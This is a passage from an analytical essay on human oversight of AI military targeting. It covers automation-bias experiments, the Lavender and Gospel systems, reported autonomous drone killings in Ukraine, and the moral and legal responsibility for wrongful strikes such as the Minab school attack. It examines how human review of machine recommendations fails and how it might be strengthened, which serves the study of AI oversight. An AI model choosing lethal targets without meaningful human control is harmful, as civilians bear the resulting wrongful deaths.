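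A reviewer may be equally careful whether she has fresh photographs or only the machine's own inputs. Suppose she always spots 80 per cent of the errors visible in the material she is given. If all of the machine's errors are visible in fresh photographs, she catches 80 per cent of them. If only one in eight is visible in the machine's inputs, she catches 10 per cent. Her errors are then correlated with the machine's, meaning that she tends to be wrong in the same cases.

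Adding reviewers does little to solve this when they all read the same record. A second independent reviewer who also caught 80 per cent would reduce the 2 remaining errors to 0.4. But if seven-eighths of the original 10 errors are invisible in the shared record, nearly 9 will remain however many people read it. The reviews at Minab seem to have failed in roughly this way, because the people checking the target relied on the label they were supposed to check.

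Working with a machine can also make a reviewer less independent over time. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images with help from an AI that made systematic errors. In one experiment, people who had used the AI kept making its errors after it was taken away, and the errors did not become rarer as they continued alone. They also carried the bias over to ambiguous images. An analyst who has spent months with a targeting program might therefore repeat its mistakes when she reviews a case without it.

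### How often people defer

Automation bias is trusting a machine too readily, and algorithm aversion is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

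In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

People with the least background in AI switched answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. That is plausible, but someone who corrects a wrong answer on good advice also switches. These rates therefore measure how readily people take an AI's advice rather than how many of its errors they accept.

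People who were worse at the task also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) reports more alarming results. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random.

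| | Experiment 1 (laboratory) | Experiment 2 (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or hold fire that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

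Having the robot in the room rather than projected on a screen made no detectable difference to these decisions. Even with a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box, people reversed 65.1 per cent of their own answers when the machine's differed. They were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilians" than an answer of "enemies", which suggests some reluctance to kill.

The participants' average confidence in their first answers was about 55 out of 100, and nobody told them who had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. Deferring to a partner who seems competent is reasonable when one is close to guessing. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, but it has something in common with the work of an officer who cannot examine the evidence behind a score and seldom learns whether the dead man was a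 fighter. It is much less like the work of an analyst who can watch live video of the truck.

### Reviewers with military training

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the aircraft task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI gave wrong advice, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent. The paper's headline figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower, apparently because they also count rounds in which the AI was right.

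The result is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at identifying aircraft, though the estimates adjust for both. The public also answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. The cadets were students who took part for a small course bonus, and they were not under enemy fire or answering to a waiting superior.

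Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they treat as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably much too high, because it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, about as many as all the easy rounds in which they had an AI adviser.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a naval experiment that was closer to real work. It analysed 36 active-duty personnel whose job training included searching sonar images of the seabed for threats. The operators completed four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. In three of them, software circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle. They rejected between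 73 and 79 per cent of the false circles, depending on the session, and accepted the rest.

That is close to the independent reviewer's 80 per cent, and the operators had much of what such a reviewer needs. They could zoom in on the sonar image, measure objects and take up to three hours. But they rejected between 17 and 22 per cent of the correct circles. At the rates from their most rested session with the software, operators checking a list of 90 right and 10 wrong targets would reject about 20 of the right ones and keep about 3 of the wrong ones.

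The software did not noticeably help participants find targets. When rested, they found 79.4 per cent of the targets with it and 78.7 per cent without it. Fatigue did not make them miss more targets, but by the last session their average confidence in their false alarms had risen from 2.1 to 2.5 out of 5. Commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy an object.

These results probably apply better to checking whether a vehicle is a tank than to checking whether a man is a fighter, because an image may not show whether he is one.

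Experience helps less when a reviewer has come to trust the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Both groups could see the raw images and knew how to read them, but they often followed the wrong suggestions anyway.

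People may catch a smaller share of a machine's errors when the machine is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who concluded that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose engineers cut a program's errors from 10 in 100 to 4, but the reviewer trusts it more and catches 40 per cent of them instead of 80. The number of errors the reviewer misses rises from 2 in 100 to 2.4.

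Advice can also influence how people weigh one life against another. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with a robot or a human assistant in command exercises. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The proportion was almost the same for robot and human assistants. When then advised to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of them returned to their original choice.

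None of these choices was a factual error. Every group received advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds without it. Choosing between four and six million deaths also differs greatly from judging one strike. But the experiment gives some reason to doubt that an officer's judgement of proportionality remains independent once a program has recommended an answer.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

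On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Pentagon's investigation was less definite. It found that the system had recorded an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported a fighter descending towards them. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain had only minutes to decide. On either account, the ship's computers held better information than the crew acted on, so teaching the crew to trust the machine less would not have helped.

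In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer of a Patriot battery, an American air-defence missile system, classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew shot the jet down, killing both airmen. In April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error by the automated aid, in units that routinely favoured the automated settings.

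The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They lacked communications equipment that would have given them independent information about more of the surrounding airspace, and their training had emphasised trusting the system.

### Lavender and Gospel

Besides Lavender, which lists people, Israel has used a system in Gaza called Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to bomb. Most of what the public knows about how officers checked either system's recommendations comes from Yuval Abraham's interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence sources.

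The 20-second check that one of them described could catch a woman listed by mistake but could not tell a fighter from his cousin. An analyst who worked with an AI targeting system told Abraham that "there is no time to delve deep into the target", and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Fitzgerald quotes this in an article that treats human oversight of such systems as an illusion. The sonar operators are evidence that it is not always one, but if the analyst's description is right, his office lacked the conditions that let those operators do well.

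The sources also said that an internal check of a sample had found about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications to be wrong. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people it reportedly marked would have been wrongly identified. If later reviewers had caught 80 per cent of these errors, 740 people would have remained wrongly listed, and if they had caught 10 per cent, 3,330 would have. The evidence used to check the sample is not publicly known. If the checkers relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they may have missed some of its errors, which would make the true error rate higher.

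The Israeli military denies using an AI system to identify militants and says that analysts must independently examine each target. That would be real review, but the military has not published records that would let outsiders check whether it happens. Citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues say that reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept.

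Both accounts could be partly true, since commanders may have accepted a low level of confidence while some officers spent only seconds on each name. If the commanders' choice was the main cause, longer checks would not have removed everyone who met the low standard, because a reviewer who applied it faithfully would have approved them.

The army could also have spent longer on each name than the reported 20 seconds, even with a list this long. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 officers working eight hours a day could finish in 39 days. The army would have had to attack more slowly at first.

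### Remedies and the evidence for them

Giving reviewers data separate from the machine's is the remedy that follows most directly from the arithmetic. An officer could check an old database entry against a new photograph, or phone data against a witness's report. None of the experiments compared reviewers who had separate data with reviewers who shared the machine's, so the size of the benefit is unknown. To keep the sources separate, whoever labels the new photograph should not read the old entry first.

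Another proposal is for the reviewer to decide before seeing the machine's answer. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of people matching faces, accuracy dropped steeply when the AI was wrong. The paper cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on bad advice when it comes only as a second opinion. But in both the aircraft and the drone experiments, participants answered first, and many of Holbrook's still abandoned their answer. An army could record the reviewer's first answer and send any disagreement with the machine to another person, who would not know which answer was the machine's.

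Slower approval helps only if the reviewer can use the time to learn something. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but the symbol was gone. Khan similarly found that American forces misidentified people as often in strikes planned far in advance as in hurried ones. An officer given an extra hour would probably reach the same answer unless she could order a new photograph or telephone someone who knows the village.

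The evidence that training helps is promising but indirect. West Point cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public, and experienced radiologists did better than inexperienced ones, though still badly. A short introduction to AI might even do harm, if Horowitz and Kahn are right about people who know a little about it. Training probably works better if it shows reviewers the machine's failures. Airport security services insert fake weapons into baggage scans to keep their staff alert, and an army could insert known civilian sites into a reviewer's queue, as long as it removed them before anyone could attack them. This would also measure how many errors each reviewer catches.

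Software could flag its own uncertainty so that reviewers spend their time on doubtful cases, but this helps only if the flags are accurate. The Air Force program that reported 90 per cent confidence while identifying a quarter of its targets correctly would have directed reviewers away from its mistakes. Reviewers may also trust assurances that have no bearing on accuracy. The cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while comparable members of the public hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" adviser in the experiment was right no more often than the other.

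In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) review research from several fields and caution that people ignore warnings they see too often. They also warn that detailed explanations, which are meant to help people check a machine, can overload them until they accept its answer without checking it. At Minab, commanders reportedly approved strikes despite warnings that the records were out of date. A system that blocked a strike until someone had replaced the old record would be harder to ignore than another warning.

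None of these experiments tested whether reviewers would refuse targets under pressure from a commander, such as one who wanted 1,000 targets by morning. Kahn and colleagues point out that senior officers are at fault if they write procedures that direct staff to trust a program more than its accuracy justifies. An army could at least count how many proposed targets each office refuses, and have someone outside the chain of command investigate a sample of both refusals and approvals. A very low refusal rate could mean that the machine is excellent or that nobody is checking, and only an investigation with its own evidence could show which.

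## Whether anyone remains morally responsible

A reviewer who had 20 seconds to check a target and no evidence of her own has a reasonable excuse for wrongly approving it. Her commander may have one too if he had good grounds to trust the review, and so may the engineers if they told the army how often their program fails. Someone can therefore be wrongly killed even though everyone involved has a reasonable excuse.

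Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming a person. She must have had control over what happened, meaning that she could have changed the outcome by acting differently. She must also have known what she was doing or been able to find out. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug from a wrongly labelled bottle lacks knowledge. But people can be to blame for lacking control or knowledge. If the driver had skipped two inspections, we would blame her for the crash even though she could not have prevented it once the brakes failed.

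### The argument for a responsibility gap

With ordinary machines, either the user or the manufacturer usually meets these conditions. Andreas Matthias gives the example of a candle in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire because he knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator can say that he did not command it to, and the programmer can say that her algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because people look for someone to blame and find that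 nobody had enough control.

The best-known version of the argument for weapons is Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. Perhaps the machine calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. One can set out the argument like this:

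1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly bear the blame when it kills wrongly.
2. A person deserves blame for a death only if she had control over it and knew, or ought to have known, what she was doing.
3. Programmers neither control nor foresee the choices of a weapon that learns and decides for itself.
4. A commander's orders influence these choices but do not determine them, so she does not control them either.
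5. The weapon cannot bear the blame, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. There is nobody else to blame.
7. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow bases both the opening requirement and his later argument against these weapons on respect for the enemy. He adds that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed their family members and why. He accepts that war always brings some accidents for which nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame, and this objection does not apply to weapons that do so only rarely.

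Few people dispute his claim about the machine. He argues that a robot can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy or remorse if we had punished the wrong one. Losing such a robot in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, so the army would have no reason to send it instead.

### What programmers and commanders can foresee

Sparrow gives two reasons not to blame programmers, but they excuse only careful and honest ones. The first is that a manufacturer that openly says its weapon may attack the wrong targets passes the responsibility to whoever uses it anyway. The second is that blaming programmers for what an autonomous machine does would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Unlike parents, however, weapons manufacturers test their products for known faults and then sell them to armies. An engineer who knows that a drone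 confuses drilling trucks with radars, and keeps quiet, meets both conditions for blame. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without advertising its dangers.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the claim about commanders, arguing that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm even though she does not make its choices. For example, the officer whose drone killed two well-drillers instead of destroying a radar decided whether to launch it, where, and for how long. If she knew that such drones pick the wrong vehicle in one attack out of 50, she also knew the risk she was taking.

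Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land off target. He thinks a weapon that chooses its own targets is different, because the officer becomes less responsible as the machine makes more of the choice itself. But another agent's choice need not reduce the officer's responsibility. A general who orders a massacre is fully responsible for it, although each of his soldiers also chose to obey. The machine's independence excuses the officer only if it prevents her from foreseeing what the machine might do.

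Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can be used to determine who is responsible for autonomous weapons. Armies already hold superiors responsible for the plans, orders and limits they give to subordinates who make their own decisions. The comparison is helpful, though a human subordinate who bombs prisoners shares the blame with their superiors, and a machine does not.

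Sparrow compares a weapon to a child soldier to show that it could choose its targets without being responsible for the choice. Children make real decisions in battle, but they are too young to bear the blame, and he argues that their commanders do not control them. He concludes that nobody is responsible when the children kill civilians. Most people would instead blame the killings on a warlord who arms ten-year-olds, because he gave guns to children who could not understand what they were doing.

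Sparrow could answer that the warlord is to blame for recruiting children, not for each killing. To apply this distinction to drones, suppose two officers carelessly launch identical drones on identical missions, and one drone hits a radar while the other kills a family. If people are to blame only for the risks they take, the two officers are equally to blame. That view is reasonable, but we blame drunk drivers for the deaths they cause as well as for driving drunk. Anyone who accepts this practice can also blame the second officer for the family's deaths.

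Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argues that the idea of Sparrow's weapon is incoherent because the weapon makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. This argument seems hasty, because a dog decides, in some sense, whom to bite and is not responsible for biting. But we usually blame the dog's owner if he knew it was dangerous, so accepting that such machines are possible does not show that no one is responsible for what they do.

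Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would help relatives and courts know whom to approach, and it might make a general more cautious about what she approves. But volunteering does not make anyone blameworthy. Punishing the general for a death she could not have foreseen would be unfair even if she had accepted responsibility, and the ordinary conditions for blame already apply to deaths she could have foreseen.

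### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

A careful officer may launch a well-tested drone for a good reason and still kill somebody by mistake. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, 2016) treats this as a familiar problem with engineered products. An engineer who builds a bridge to withstand all but the rarest floods has done nothing wrong if an even worse flood destroys it. Similarly, a regulator could set a tolerable failure rate for an autonomous weapon. If the weapon fails more often than that, someone built, approved or used it badly, but mistakes within the rate are accidents.

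Unlike people who cross a bridge, civilians near a target bear the risk without the benefit. Simpson and Müller therefore ask whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. Under this test, an army could not protect its own soldiers by using a weapon that endangers civilians more than human soldiers would. Their approach also needs evidence that armies rarely have. If the limit were one wrongful attack in 1,000, testers would have to observe about 3,000 realistic attacks with no wrongful ones to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon met it.

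Matthias anticipated this reply in a footnote, where he says that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible. A stranded passenger cannot work out whom to blame from the fact that 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly. Matthias is right about this, but sometimes nobody is to blame, and a rate agreed in advance helps to distinguish those cases from negligence. He accepts a similar answer for ordinary accidents, whose costs society shares through taxes and insurance.

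In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that either no one is to blame for a harm, or designers, manufacturers, regulators and others are indirectly to blame. They think the real defect is a control gap, which exists when a machine responds to its surroundings less well than it should and so poses an unacceptable risk. A drone that cannot detect a family standing beside a radar truck might have such a gap even if it has never hurt anyone. This idea is more useful to an army than Sparrow's question of who is to blame for a death, because engineers can look for a control gap before a launch.

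Sparrow can still reply, with good reason, that using machines could reduce the number of people to blame without reducing the number killed. A human pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers can be tried for murder, but if an autonomous aircraft bombs them and nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, their deaths are only an accident.

People who learn of a wrongful killing want to punish somebody, but as robots cause more harm, there may be no appropriate person to punish. John Danaher calls this a retribution gap in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), and warns that people may then punish a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes a related objection to military robots, that there would be "no appropriate subject of punishment".

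People look for culprits even after earthquakes, so wanting to punish somebody does not show that anybody deserves it. The threat of prison deters some soldiers from killing prisoners, but it cannot deter a machine. However, engineers can correct a fault in every copy of a program, which no court can do with soldiers. A government could give victims' relatives an explanation and compensation without finding anyone guilty, but many would probably feel that this was not enough.

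### The drones near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia

People often cite two reported attacks in Ukraine as proof that machines have begun to kill on their own. The evidence for the one near Bakhmut comes almost entirely from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who described it at a press event in London. New Scientist published his account on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). He said that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters had flown three to five kilometres towards the front and then entered a "Terminator mode", in which AI searched for and attacked targets and nobody could watch through the drones' cameras or call them off.

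Piloted drones sent afterwards found a truck and a couple of soldiers, whom the observers took to be victims of the test. According to HuffPost Greece, there is no footage of the attacks, and Kokhanovskyy did not supervise the test. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, a Hungarian report, adds that his present company took no part, although he claims first-hand knowledge. Because the men were at the front, a shell or another drone could have killed them instead.

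Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the account as unconfirmed. This is fairer than Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, which calls the incident the first confirmed death caused by a fully autonomous robot weapon. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, so he has a commercial interest in what people think drones can do.

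The Zaporizhzhia attack of 6 July 2026 is better documented. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that the drone was one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Ukrainian officials said the small computer inside was unencrypted, so they could read stored images of the terrain and code showing which objects the software had been trained to recognise and attack. They showed reporters two wrecked drones of the same kind. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered computers were its products, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

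This makes remote control very unlikely. The software probably chose the target, but this is less certain and has not been proven. The terrain images were for navigation, and a drone can follow such images to a point somebody fixed in advance. The code shows only what the software could do, and the drone exploded before reaching the propane tanks it was apparently heading for. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article, and almost all the technical evidence comes from Ukraine, a party to the war.

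Even if both accounts are accurate, neither attack is a good example of a responsibility gap. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything will be dead" in the area the drones searched. If the drones had found a wounded man or a villager who had refused to leave, the people who launched them could not have claimed surprise. The reported victims were enemy soldiers, so nobody has alleged a wrongful death. But the test provided little evidence of how safe the drones were. Even if all ten had attacked only soldiers and military vehicles, that would rule out only wrongful-attack rates above about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

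In Zaporizhzhia, somebody directed an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, where there were likely to be customers and staff. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the deaths and observes that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". But someone who leaves a bomb at a petrol station does not select his victims either, and we blame him for killing them. (The law treats intention differently from moral blame.)

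The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. If so, the three people died because of a steering error, as they might have from a shell that fell short. Sparrow holds that the person who orders such a shot is responsible for it. He wrote in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and the Zaporizhzhia drone seems closer to those than to the scheming aircraft he imagined.

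The cases do not fit Matthias's main example either, because the drones were not learning from the battlefield, as Homeland Security News Wire notes. Matthias also worried about trained networks whose contents nobody can read. That concern applies here, but it would matter more if a drone had done something its makers had no reason to expect.

How much blame each person deserves in Zaporizhzhia depends on facts that are not public, such as who picked the petrol station and whether the crew knew the system was experimental. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones there since May. If that is right, the officials who continued the tests had about two months of results to learn from and are probably more to blame than a crew that followed instructions. They would still be responsible even if Russian secrecy prevents anyone from naming them.

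### The problem of many hands

Armies can also lose track of responsibility without any autonomous machine. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, which arises because so many officials contribute to government decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. This differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame even when there is a complete record of who did and knew what. With many hands, such a record might show that 20 people each did something slightly wrong, or that none of them did.

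Small faults can combine into a large one. Suppose five people check every target independently, and each misses one error in ten. One error in 100,000 gets past all five. Now suppose each relaxes because she expects the others to catch whatever she misses, and each misses half of the errors. One error in 32 now gets through. Each of the five can truthfully say that if she alone had relaxed, the figure would have been one in 20,000. Together they have made an error about 3,000 times more likely to lead to a strike.

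Thompson thought it was a mistake to automatically blame whoever is at the top, or to blame only the organisation as a whole. He wanted to examine what each official did and whether their excuse was good. For example, "someone else would have done the same" is usually a poor excuse. At Minab, the analyst who recorded a remark about the site in 2019 has a much better defence than commanders who reportedly approved targets despite warnings that the records were out of date. Those commanders knew about the danger and could have delayed the strikes.

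Sometimes this examination finds no individual fault close to proportionate to the harm. Isaac Taylor argued in 2021 that organisations can then be responsible for what autonomous weapons do. He relied on an account of group agency by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. On this account, a group is an agent if it forms judgements and aims of its own and acts on them. The group is fit to be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the reasons on each side, and controls which option it takes.

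A group's judgement can differ from its members'. Suppose three officers must decide whether a building is military and whether it is free of civilians. Their headquarters takes a majority vote on each question and attacks if both answers are yes.

| | Is it military? | Is it free of civilians? | Would this officer attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
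| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority answer | Yes | Yes | No |

The headquarters attacks, although two of the three officers think it should not. If the strike kills a family, it would be odd to blame Officer B, who said that civilians were there. It makes more sense to blame the headquarters for using a procedure that let two officers outvote her on that point. List has since compared organisations with AI systems, because both can act on judgements that no individual person made.

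But someone chose the voting rule and could have worked out that it would do this. Blaming an institution often leads to an inquiry into who designed its procedures. Danaher's worry also applies here, because nobody can imprison a headquarters, and if it pays a fine, the money comes from taxpayers who had no part in the strike. An institution can still admit fault, compensate relatives and change its rules, which for many purposes is more useful than punishing one person.

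Both problems can occur in the same strike. Sparrow points out that a responsibility gap may arise even when people have the last word. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets radar signals and displays other aircraft as icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot may be blameless for trusting it. If a human radar operator had carelessly given her the same false report, the operator would be to blame. When the error comes from a program, someone has to investigate the people who trained, tested and bought the program, and they may be as numerous as the officials in Thompson's governments.

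The two problems call for different remedies. If nobody can predict what a weapon will do, an army can choose not to use it or confine it to places where its mistakes would hurt nobody. If the problem is that many people contribute to the decision, the army can make one officer responsible for confirming that somebody has checked each target against current evidence. She would deserve blame for approving an unchecked target if she had time to look, access to the evidence and the power to stop the strike. Without these, she would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and her appointment would mainly protect her superiors.

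## Whether the law can hold anyone liable

An officer who had the time, evidence and authority to stop a wrongful strike but approved it anyway deserves blame. To convict her, a court would also need an offence that covers what she did, proof of what she knew, and jurisdiction.

After the Minab strike, prosecutors could in principle charge the people who planned it or their commanders. Iran could claim compensation from the United States, and the families could sue the company that supplied the software. A criminal case faces serious obstacles because the software is opaque and many people and systems contributed to the strike. These obstacles hardly matter to Iran's claim, which fails for other reasons.

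### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or against a school that is not a military objective. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. A person has knowledge if she is aware of the relevant facts, or is aware that a result will follow "in the ordinary course of events". A planner who believes a school is a barracks does not know she is attacking a school.

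An officer who follows a program's recommendation normally intends to hit the target it names. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, suggest that the issue is then whether she made a reasonable mistake, which depends partly on what people knew about the program's limits. The Rome Statute is more lenient. Under Article 32, even an unreasonable mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the required intent or knowledge. But the more unreasonable the belief, the more likely judges are to doubt that she held it.

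Suppose software proposes 100 targets and an officer approves strikes on all of them, knowing that each name has a one in ten chance of being wrong. Each man is probably a fighter, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are fighters is about 1 in 38,000, so she is practically certain to kill somebody who isn't. Under the rule on knowledge, a prosecutor could argue that she knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events. However, Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that international criminal law ties intent to a specific attack. The prosecutor's argument would also make most commanders of long air campaigns criminals, since some strikes always go wrong.

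Many lawyers think recklessness is enough for a war crime. A reckless attacker realises there is a substantial risk of hitting civilians and takes it without good reason, whereas a negligent one fails to notice a risk she should have noticed. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. It held that "wilful" attacks on civilians include reckless ones but not merely negligent ones. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) questions whether this view deserves its wide acceptance as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states without a treaty. ICC judges would have to start from Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which does not mention recklessness.

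Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) objects that a recklessness standard would criminalise lawful attacks. People who bomb a munitions factory may know that the explosion will kill some nearby civilians. If recklessness counted as intent, a court could convict them of attacking civilians without asking whether the deaths were disproportionate.

This is a good objection to a standard that covers every risk to civilians, but a narrower standard could cover only recklessness about what the target is. The people who bomb the factory know it is a factory. Someone who fires at a building while suspecting it may be a school is taking a different kind of risk, and a court could punish that without changing the rule on proportionality.

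Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, applied these ideas to Minab in the institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She says failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failure at Minab was so apparent, and its result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to argue that those responsible had not at least consciously accepted the risk.

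Her general point is right, but her conclusion about Minab goes further than the evidence she had in March. The murals and playground show what a careful person would have seen, which proves negligence. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor must show that a particular person realised there was a risk and went ahead. CNN later reported that commanders approved strikes despite warnings about outdated records, which is better evidence of recklessness if one of those warnings concerned this target and the commander had seen it.

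Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) doubts that the attack violated the principle of distinction, assuming the attackers believed in good faith that the building belonged to the base. It also finds no proportionality issue, because attackers who make that mistake expect no civilian harm to weigh. But it considers a violation of the duty to take precautions almost certain.

The Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians does not require proof that the attack killed anyone, so distributed causation is less of a problem here than distributed knowledge. The analyst who noticed changes at the site in 2019 is not reported to have taken part in the attack, and his or her remark never reached the commanders. Criminal law does not combine what one person knew with what another person did. If software contributed, investigators also have to establish what it showed each person at the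 time, which Scharf and Bazzy warn may be impossible if the system has changed since.

### The UN mission's finding

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, published its report on the strike (A/HRC/63/61). *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the panel found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States "committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack". The panel wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. It interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, photographs and videos, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile.

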